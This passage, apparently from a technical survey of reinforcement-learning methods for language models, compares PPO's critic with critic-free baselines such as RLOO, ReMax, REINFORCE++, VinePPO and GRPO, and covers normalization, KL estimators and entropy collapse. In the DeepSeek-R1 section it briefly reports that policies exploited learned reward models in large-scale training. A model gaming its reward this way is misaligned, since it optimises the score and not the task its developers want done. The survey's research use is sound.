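The PPO figures look too low to represent a well-tuned run. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient and 61 for RLOO with four samples. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. Huang and colleagues' PPO policy of the same size and model family beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, though with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table is stronger evidence that simple methods work, and are easier to get working, than that PPO performs worse at its best. Ahmadian and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not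 studied over-optimization or checked the win rates against human judgments.

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) cites this argument as the reason for training a video-game agent with undiscounted REINFORCE. It also reports that Google DeepMind had used REINFORCE for recent language models.

### ReMax and REINFORCE++

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, had reached a similar position a few months before *Back to Basics*. Their baseline is the reward of the greedy response $\bar y$, which takes the most probable token at every step:

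$$\hat A=r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)$$

The greedy response depends on the prompt and the policy but not on which response the policy sampled, so the estimate stays unbiased. Li and colleagues wanted a baseline for each prompt because the scale of rewards varies so much between prompts. In one small batch, their Llama-2-7B model's rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. A baseline averaged over all prompts would penalize a good answer to a prompt on which every answer scores low.

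If the toy policy's rewards are 3 for A and 2 for B, ReMax subtracts 2, the reward of the greedy response B, and the advantages are 1 and 0. The variance of a single-sample estimate falls from 1.42 to 0.105. Li and colleagues proved that, with two actions and positive rewards, ReMax lowers the variance when the better action's probability is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the variance can rise. They considered this acceptable, even useful, because it slows training when over-optimization becomes a risk.

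Llama-2-7B was trained on Anthropic's dialogues with ReMax, PPO and DPO, and GPT-4 compared each version's answers to 805 prompts with the supervised model's. ReMax beat the supervised model 81.4% of the time, PPO 78.3% and DPO 68.3%. With this working PPO baseline, the lead of ReMax, the simpler method, over PPO shrank to about three points.

REINFORCE++ needs only one response per prompt. In the basic version, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, keep PPO's clipped objective but replace the critic with statistics of the whole batch:

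$$A_t=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},\qquad \hat A_t=\frac{A_t-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

Each sample affects the mean and standard deviation used to normalize it, which introduces a bias. The bias vanishes as the batch grows and is small with a thousand or more samples.

The batch mean ignores how difficult each prompt is. Suppose the batch has a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and there is no KL penalty. If the policy answers a prompt correctly four times out of four, each response gets an advantage of 1, whereas RLOO would give each an advantage of 0. Hu and colleagues therefore offer a second version for harder tasks, which subtracts the mean reward of the responses to the same prompt before normalizing over the batch. They distinguish it from group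 relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the same mean but divides by the standard deviation within each prompt's group.

On a chat benchmark with Llama-3-8B, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6 with four responses each, and ReMax scored 45.1. These differences are small, so the choice among these baselines seems to matter little for chat.

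### Memory and sampling costs

| Method | Source of the baseline | Networks trained | Minimum responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 2 | 1 |
| ReMax | Greedy response | 1 | 2, one of them only for the baseline |
| RLOO | Other responses | 1 | 2, all used for training |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch average | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues found that the critic, with its gradients, optimizer and intermediate results, took up 46% of GPU memory when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Their method, ReMax, has no critic, and training with it fitted on four 80 GB GPUs. PPO fitted only after they moved the optimizer's data to CPU memory, which slows training. An epoch took 2.9 hours with PPO and 1.8 hours with ReMax.

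The time saved depends on how long generation takes. If generating a response takes $t_{\text{gen}}$ and training one network on it takes $t_{\text{back}}$, PPO needs $t_{\text{gen}}+2t_{\text{back}}$ per response and ReMax needs $2t_{\text{gen}}+t_{\text{back}}$. ReMax is therefore faster when $t_{\text{gen}}<t_{\text{back}}$, as in these tests with samples of 512 tokens. Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens per response, so generating a second response solely for the baseline could take longer than training a critic. RLOO trains on every response it generates, but for a fixed number of responses it covers fewer prompts.

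### How well PPO's critic predicts

These results came mostly from chat and summarization, where a response has no obvious turning points. A mathematical solution can fail at a single step, so assigning credit to the right tokens should matter more. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested whether PPO's critic identifies such steps.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on competition problems from the MATH dataset. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy complete it 256 times and took the share of correct answers. The critic's prediction was rarely within 0.05 of this value early in training, but was in about 65% of cases by the end. It often rated hopeless solutions as promising and promising ones as hopeless. In a second test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated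 the best one highest. For most of the training, it did so about as often as chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suspected that the critic had memorized common openings and could not generalize to the more varied later steps.

The critic looked well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the final rewards. But a critic can score well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it compare two continuations of the same solution.

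VinePPO replaces the critic with more sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy generates $K$ continuations, normally nine, and their average reward is the estimate of the value at that point. A step's advantage is the change in value from its start to its end, and every token in the step gets that same advantage. If two of nine continuations succeed from the start of a step and eight of nine succeed from its end, the advantage is $8/9-2/9\approx0.67$. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them.

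The estimates are unbiased but coarse. They were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, but an average of nine successes and failures can never be that close when the true value is 0.5. Much of this accuracy must come from points where the outcome is already nearly certain. The measured advantages are consistent with this, since most steps barely changed the chance of success.

VinePPO beat PPO, RLOO and GRPO on MATH and on grade-school problems, with both DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B. The team had tuned PPO extensively and gave VinePPO the same settings, so the gain over PPO comes from better value estimates. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and five times as long with the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 and 3.0 times faster overall, and it saved the 112 GB of memory that a 7-billion-parameter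 critic and its optimizer occupy.

These findings are evidence against both PPO's critic and the conclusion in *Back to Basics* that partial responses need no values of their own. Both papers can be right for the tasks they tested. The extra computation also limits where VinePPO is practical. A ten-step solution needs about 90 continuations, and doubling both the solution's length and its number of steps quadruples the number of extra tokens.

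### Repairing the critic

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) argued that the critic fails in long reasoning because of how PPO recipes initialize and train it. When they ran ordinary PPO on mathematical problems that need long solutions, responses soon became much shorter and less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues traced this first to initializing the critic from a reward model, which gave lower scores to partial responses the earlier they broke off. When the critic uses these scores as predictions, they rise along the response, so each token seems to improve the outcome. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.001 per token. At $\lambda=0.95$, the weighted sum of these increases gives an early token a false advantage of about 0.02, while the last token gets only 0.001. They blamed this bias towards early tokens for the shorter responses.

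The second cause is that, with $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward contributes almost nothing to the critic's training targets or the policy's advantages at early tokens. The critic then learns early values mostly from its own predictions at later tokens, and any initial error persists.

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

- Before the main training, a fixed supervised policy writes responses and the critic learns to predict their actual final rewards.
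- During training, the critic's targets use $\lambda=1$, while the policy's advantages still use 0.95 to keep the noise down.

This raised PPO's score from 5.6 to 49.0 on recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US high-school competition. Yuan and colleagues also claim that the critic, whatever its quality, adds no bias to the policy's gradient. That is true only of the prediction subtracted as a baseline. At $\lambda=0.95$, errors in the critic's later predictions still bias the gradient, so the method depends on a good critic.

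*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, extends VC-PPO with a $\lambda$ for the policy that depends on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, for example, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. A token's advantage depends mainly on about the next $\alpha l$ tokens, or 5% of the response, at any length. Early tokens still get almost none of the final reward directly. Their signal comes through the critic, so training the critic with $\lambda=1$ remains essential.

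Starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 after 5,000 steps, while plain PPO scored about 5. None of several VAPO runs crashed. VAPO beat DAPO, a critic-free method trained from the same base model, by about ten points, or three of the test's 30 questions. The critic may not account for all of that lead, because VAPO also uses DAPO's changes to clipping and loss averaging and adds a supervised loss on correct responses. The result refutes the view that PPO with a critic cannot handle long reasoning, but it does not show that the repaired critic can tell a good step from a bad one, a test that the critic in *VinePPO* failed. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) raises a similar doubt on theoretical grounds and calls for better ways to approximate values in symbolic tasks such as mathematics.

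### Critics in multi-step tasks

Most laboratories did not return to the critic. In September 2026, *Unlocking the Critic* still described computing the baseline from several samples of the same prompt as the standard recipe for reasoning models. The paper's own method relies unusually heavily on a critic. It takes a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematical problems, freezes and calibrates the critic, and continues training the policy with the critic's predictions as the only reward. According to the paper, a well-pretrained critic is accurate enough for this over the later part of a response, where Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the critic's largest errors.

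Evidence from models that use tools is mixed. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to solve mathematical problems with Python code. The version of REINFORCE++ with a group baseline averaged 24.1% across several competitions, GRPO 22.6% and PPO with a critic 21.9%.

*FOCUS* (2026) reports the opposite result on longer tasks, using a critic trained on the outcomes of extra continuations. The method samples these only at the points where they should reduce the critic's error most. The critic estimates values everywhere else, so FOCUS, unlike VinePPO, does not need continuations at every step. At equal generation budgets, FOCUS beat both GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, web research and locating relevant code. With Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 55.4% on the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, 7.2 points more than the best alternative.

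## GRPO and the corrections to its normalization (2024–2026)

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) made comparison within a group of responses the usual substitute for a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it in the same month as *Back to Basics*. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and, like RLOO, takes its baseline from responses to the same prompt. It also divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the response's summed token loss by its length. Most later corrections concern these two divisions.

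### The GRPO update

One update goes as follows.

1. The policy writes $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to a prompt.
2. A reward model or a rule gives each response a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm standardizes the rewards within the group, and every token of a response gets the result as its advantage:
$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$
4. The policy takes a gradient step to increase
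$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of one token, $|y_i|$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $k_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

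Shao and colleagues wanted to do without a critic because they thought it was computationally demanding and hard to train accurately when only the last token receives a score. They argued that comparing responses to the same prompt suits reward models, which learn from such comparisons. The paper also describes a version with a reward for each reasoning step. This version standardizes all the step rewards in the group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the standardized rewards for its own step and later ones.

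### Results in DeepSeekMath

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). They sampled 64 responses per question, with at most 1,024 tokens each, scored them with a learned reward model, and set $\beta=0.04$.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
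| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Accuracy rose about as much on the Chinese benchmarks, which the reinforcement-learning data did not cover. The table compares GRPO only with the model before GRPO training, so it doesn't show whether GRPO is better than PPO. Training made only one policy update after each round of sampling, so clipping never took effect, and these gains came from REINFORCE with a KL term and rewards standardized within each group.

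DeepSeek published a comparison with PPO a year later, in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). On MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with the usual $\lambda=0.95$ did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with $\lambda=1$ nearly matched it. Ahmadian and colleagues had also found $\lambda=1$ best. DeepSeek's case for GRPO was therefore mainly the practical one that it needs no critic and no search for $\lambda$.

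### DeepSeek-R1 and verifiable rewards

DeepSeek then applied GRPO to a much larger base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

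| Setting | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learned reward model | Rules |
| Responses per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum response length | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a vote among several answers. Responses also grew steadily longer, which DeepSeek interpreted as the model learning to think more about a problem.

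DeepSeek's training placed few limits on how far the policy could move from its starting point. The KL coefficient was small, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of the final DeepSeek-R1 model, the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ was 10, fifty times PPO's usual value. With this setting, a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient only after becoming 11 times as likely. A token with a negative advantage never loses its gradient, because the lower bound is $1-10=-9$ and a probability ratio is never negative. DeepSeek reported that a lower $\epsilon$ removed the gradient from many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

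The final model's last stage of reinforcement learning also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on these preference-based rewards risked over-optimization.

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1. That success left open which parts of GRPO are necessary, and researchers soon began testing its normalization.

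### Centering and standardizing a group

For the previous section's group, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean of 0.25 leaves an advantage of 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each wrong one. These are RLOO's advantages, 1 and $-1/3$, multiplied by $3/4$. For a group of $G$ responses the factor is $(G-1)/G$, which a change in learning rate can offset, so centering by the group mean does not bias the direction of the gradient.

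The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$, and dividing by it gives 1.73 and −0.58. Each prompt has its own standard deviation, so this step changes how much prompts count relative to each other. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $\mu$ be the share of correct responses, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability of correct and wrong responses. Leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, centering alone gives the update

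$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\mu)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\mu(1-\mu)\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

The factor $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the square of the standard deviation $\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore leaves an update of $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$.

| Rewards | Centered advantages (correct, wrong) | Standardized advantages | Update factor, centered | Update factor, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
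| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25, −0.75 | 0.58, −1.73 | 0.188 | 0.433 |

An evenly split group gets the largest update factor with either centering or standardization, but standardization brings other groups' factors closer to the even group's. When one response in four is correct, the factor is 75% of the even group's with centering and 87% with standardization. When one in eight is correct, it is 44% with centering and 66% with standardization.

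*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims that GRPO puts the most emphasis on prompts whose responses are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect, and very little on those whose responses are evenly split. A single rare response does get a larger advantage, which is 2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. But the total update for the prompt is not larger unless $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is much larger for lopsided groups.

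The reweighting also depends on group size. In a group of two or three, every mixture of right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only rescales the updates. In very large groups, centering maximizes the average success rate $p$, while standardization maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Under standardization, a one-point gain in success rate therefore counts 2.3 times as much at $p=0.05$ as at $p=0.5$.

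Bay and Yearick measured this difficulty bias on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each. They counted problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% as extreme. In the large-group limit, standardization raises the extreme problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, so the bias is modest at common group sizes.

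### Groups with equal rewards

As with RLOO, when every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and only the KL term, if there is one, produces a gradient. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

If samples are independent and succeed with probability $p$, all $G$ samples in a group receive the same reward with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. At $p=0.25$, this is 32% for groups of four and 10% for groups of eight. The rate is much higher on Big-Math because many of its problems are very easy or very hard for the model. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups would give no signal at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and larger groups would rarely help on those problems. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards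 groups with equal rewards and samples other prompts to replace them.

Almost equal rewards cause a different problem. Lian warns that dividing by a standard deviation near zero can produce disproportionately large advantages. If a learned reward model scores two responses 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1, even if the 0.01 difference is only noise. In Lian's experiments, larger groups made GRPO more stable and more accurate.

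### Division by response length

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in the GRPO objective gives each response the same total weight, whatever its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this biases the gradient, because the policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the summed token log-probabilities without dividing by length.

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length in tokens. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the longer response is penalized a tenth as much, so training favors longer wrong responses. Among correct responses, the division favors shorter ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more.

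Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspected it came from pretraining code, where text is packed into sequences of fixed length and dividing by length only rescales the loss by a constant.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), a corrected version of GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response length. Its advantages equal RLOO's up to a scaling factor. Other methods, including DAPO, replace the response length with the total number of tokens in the group.

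The table compares the three rules for a group with two correct responses of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 700 tokens. Every advantage is 1 or −1, and the maximum length is 2,000 tokens.

| Rule | Weight per token, 100-token wrong response | Weight per token, 700-token wrong response | Long wrong response's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each response, then the group (GRPO) | 0.0025 | 0.00036 | 25% |
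| Average over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 70% |
| Divide by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 70% |

Under both DAPO's rule and Dr. GRPO's, a wrong answer can't reduce its penalty per token relative to the rest of the group by being longer. The rules differ when the long response grows from 700 to 1,700 tokens. Under DAPO's rule, the group's total doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which halves the weight of every token in it, including those in the correct responses. Under Dr. GRPO's rule, the weights stay the same. DAPO's rule therefore removes the length bias within a prompt but still gives less weight per token to prompts with long responses. Both rules let long responses supply most of the gradient, which can make it noisier.

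### Measured effects on length and accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Both made responses longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow out of control. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A comparison on a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining gave similar results. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so these runs do not separate their effects, though one would expect removing the division by length to shorten wrong answers.

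They also suggested that the length bias contributed to the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses. Their measurements on 500 MATH questions support this only weakly. Among responses that were not truncated, wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base averaged 1,039 characters and correct ones 621, a ratio of 1.67. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the averages were 8,206 and 4,965, a ratio of 1.65. A bias towards long wrong answers should have raised the ratio, although training also changed which questions fell into each group. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* also uses importance ratios for whole responses and does not divide by length, so as written it lacks the bias, though it may be shorthand for the token-level version.

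Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs. The model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 51.4%. But the untrained model already averaged 38.2% without the prompt template, so nearly half of the improvement in the average could come from undoing harm done by the template. They reported no matching GRPO run at this size, so the result shows that the simpler update trains well but not that it produces a more accurate model than GRPO.

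Papers continued to differ in how they normalized. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, kept GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* averaged over all tokens in the group instead of within each response, but still divided by the standard deviation.

### The case for keeping the standard deviation

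Lambert objects that removing the standard deviation gives less weight to prompts on which only a few responses are correct. These can be the hardest problems, where a rare success is especially informative. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to nearly solved problems, where a rare failure gets a large negative advantage.

Bay and Yearick's simulation supports Lambert's point. They trained 6,000 one-parameter policies, one per prompt, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the initially hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with standardization and 0.88 without it. Part of the gap may come from step size, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles each update. The policies also share no parameters, so training on one prompt cannot help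 or harm performance on another, as it can in a language model.

Standardization also makes updates independent of the reward's units. Multiplying every score by ten leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but makes Dr. GRPO's ten times as large. This independence is useful with learned reward models, whose scores can vary much more on some prompts than on others. With 0/1 rewards, the units are already fixed. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does, also removes the units but keeps the relative weights of prompts.

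The choice of normalization also affects tuning. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, with one correct response in a group of eight, dropping the standard deviation makes advantages almost three times smaller. Dropping the length division without replacing it with a constant increases the loss by a factor of about 1,000 to 30,000. A comparison that keeps the learning rate and gradient clipping fixed may therefore reflect the change in scale as well as the change in objective.

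### KL estimators in the loss and in the reward

For the KL term, Shao and colleagues used an estimator that Schulman had described in 2020, commonly called $k_3$. With $u=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled token, the three common estimators are:

| Estimator | Formula | Average over the policy's samples | Expected gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $u$ | KL divergence | Zero |
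| $k_2$ | $\tfrac12u^2$ | Close to the KL divergence when $u$ is small | Gradient of the KL divergence |
| $k_3$ | $e^{-u}+u-1$ | KL divergence | Gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ |

The last column applies to a single position and fresh samples. A single $k_1$ estimate can be negative even though the divergence never is. $k_3$ avoids this, and its value is unbiased, as both DeepSeek papers say, but its gradient is biased.

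The KL divergence depends on the policy through both the log-ratio $u$ of each token and how often the policy samples that token. Differentiating an estimator in the loss captures only the dependence through the log-ratio. The correct gradient is the average of $u\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which a penalty of $-\beta u$ in the reward produces. Differentiating $k_1$ gives $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, whose average is zero, so $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-e^{-u})\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The factor $1-e^{-u}$ is close to $u$ when the policy is near the reference model, but it never exceeds 1 for tokens that have become more likely and becomes very large in magnitude for tokens that have become much less likely.

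In the toy problem, the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.25. If the policy has raised it to 0.5, the correct KL gradient on A's logit is 0.275 and that of $k_3$ averages 0.25, so the difference hardly matters. At 0.99, the correct gradient is 0.056, while that of $k_3$ averages 0.74, about 13 times as much. Almost all of this average comes from the 1% of samples that are B, for which the factor is −74. Most groups of 16 would contain no B and produce a small gradient, while an occasional group would produce a very large one.

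Placement also affects how the penalty spreads over a response. When the penalty is in the reward, a later token's penalty also counts against the earlier tokens that led to it, whereas GRPO's loss term adjusts each token only for the divergence at its own position. A penalty in the reward also adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token and $\beta=0.05$, a response of 10,000 tokens loses 5 points, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO averages over the tokens, so its penalty stays at 0.0005. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's cumulative penalty may keep responses from growing longer.

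Moving the KL penalty into GRPO's reward would create another problem, because GRPO would then standardize the penalty along with the rest of the reward. In a group of correct responses, the rewards would differ only by small KL penalties, and dividing by their standard deviation would inflate these differences to the size of a normal reward signal. Shao and colleagues put the KL term in the loss to avoid complicating the advantages.

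As in other training with verifiable rewards, many GRPO runs drop the KL term. Liu and colleagues did so partly to save the memory and computation used by the reference model. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* omitted it to encourage exploration. In Lian's arithmetic experiments, the effect of the KL coefficient was not monotonic, so a smaller penalty was not always better.

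## Entropy collapse in reasoning training (2025–2026)

GRPO stalls under any normalization if the policy becomes so certain that it generates nearly the same solution every time, because the responses within most groups then get equal rewards. Researchers track policy entropy, the policy's average uncertainty about the next token, to detect this. At an entropy of 0, the policy always generates the same response to a prompt.

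In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, using verifiable rewards and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 steps, a third of training, accounted for 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain.

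*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were more miscalibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

### The fitted relation between reward and entropy

Cui and colleagues found that one simple curve fitted all their runs. With $R$ for accuracy on test problems and $H$ for policy entropy,

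$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. At $H=0$ the formula gives $R=b-a$, which is the highest accuracy the policy can reach if the relation holds. For example, if $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, accuracy is 41.8% at an entropy of 0.6, 48.9% at 0.1, and at most 50%. Once entropy has fallen to 0.1, further training can add only about one percentage point.

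Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps, and found the same curve each time. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the curve's two coefficients changed smoothly with model size. The team also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. These small errors are less impressive because most of the change in entropy and accuracy usually happens in that first 15% of training.

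A good fit does not show that falling entropy causes the plateau, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often lie on a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data, so the relation is not universal.

### Why entropy falls

The direction of the change follows from a short calculation. Take one position, with token probabilities $\pi_a$ and logits $z_a$. For a small change in the logits,

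$$dH=-\sum_a\log\pi_a\,d\pi_a,\qquad d\pi_a=\pi_a\Big(dz_a-\sum_b\pi_b\,dz_b\Big)$$

The first equation has no other term because the probabilities always sum to 1. Substituting the second into it gives

$$dH=-\Big(\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_a\,dz_a]-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_a]\,\mathbb{E}[dz_a]\Big)=-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\,dz_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. If every logit is a separate parameter, a policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $z_a$ by $\eta\,\pi_aA_a$, where $A_a$ is the token's advantage. Therefore

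$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\ \pi_aA_a\big)$$

For the natural gradient, the second term in the covariance is just $A_a$. *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the same derivation for the ordinary gradient.

Entropy can rise or fall in the toy policy from earlier, which has probabilities of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. If B is the correct response, the covariance is 0.077 and a step lowers entropy by $0.077\eta$. If A is correct, the same step raises entropy by that amount. Entropy rises only until A reaches a probability of 0.5. After that, the correct response is also the more likely one, and further learning lowers entropy toward zero.

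Pretrained models resemble the case in which B is correct, because their likely answers are more often right. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with on-policy GRPO, treating each whole response as one action. It was large early in training, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. Successful learning therefore involves some loss of entropy, but it is unclear how much of that loss training can avoid.

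### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A few tokens account for most of the effect. For each token in a batch, Cui and colleagues computed

$$c_i=\big(\log\pi_i-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(\hat A_i-\overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars denote batch averages. The mean of $c_i$ over all tokens was 0.003 in the first training step, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. They proposed two ways to restrain such tokens:

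- Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with $c_i$ between 1 and 5 and removes their gradient. It does this to 0.02% of all tokens, or 200 in a batch of a million.
- KL-Cov penalizes the tokens with the highest $c_i$ for moving away from the policy that sampled them. It applies to 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

The most extreme values of $c_i$ come mainly from unlikely tokens in wrong responses. Ordinary training would make these tokens even rarer. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.5 and the average advantage is 0. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a wrong response, with an advantage of −1, has a $c_i$ of 4.1. A token with a probability of 1 in the only correct response out of eight has an advantage of 2.65 but a $c_i$ of only 1.3.

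The comparison below also includes clip-higher, which raises the upper limit on PPO's importance ratio from 1.2 to 1.28.

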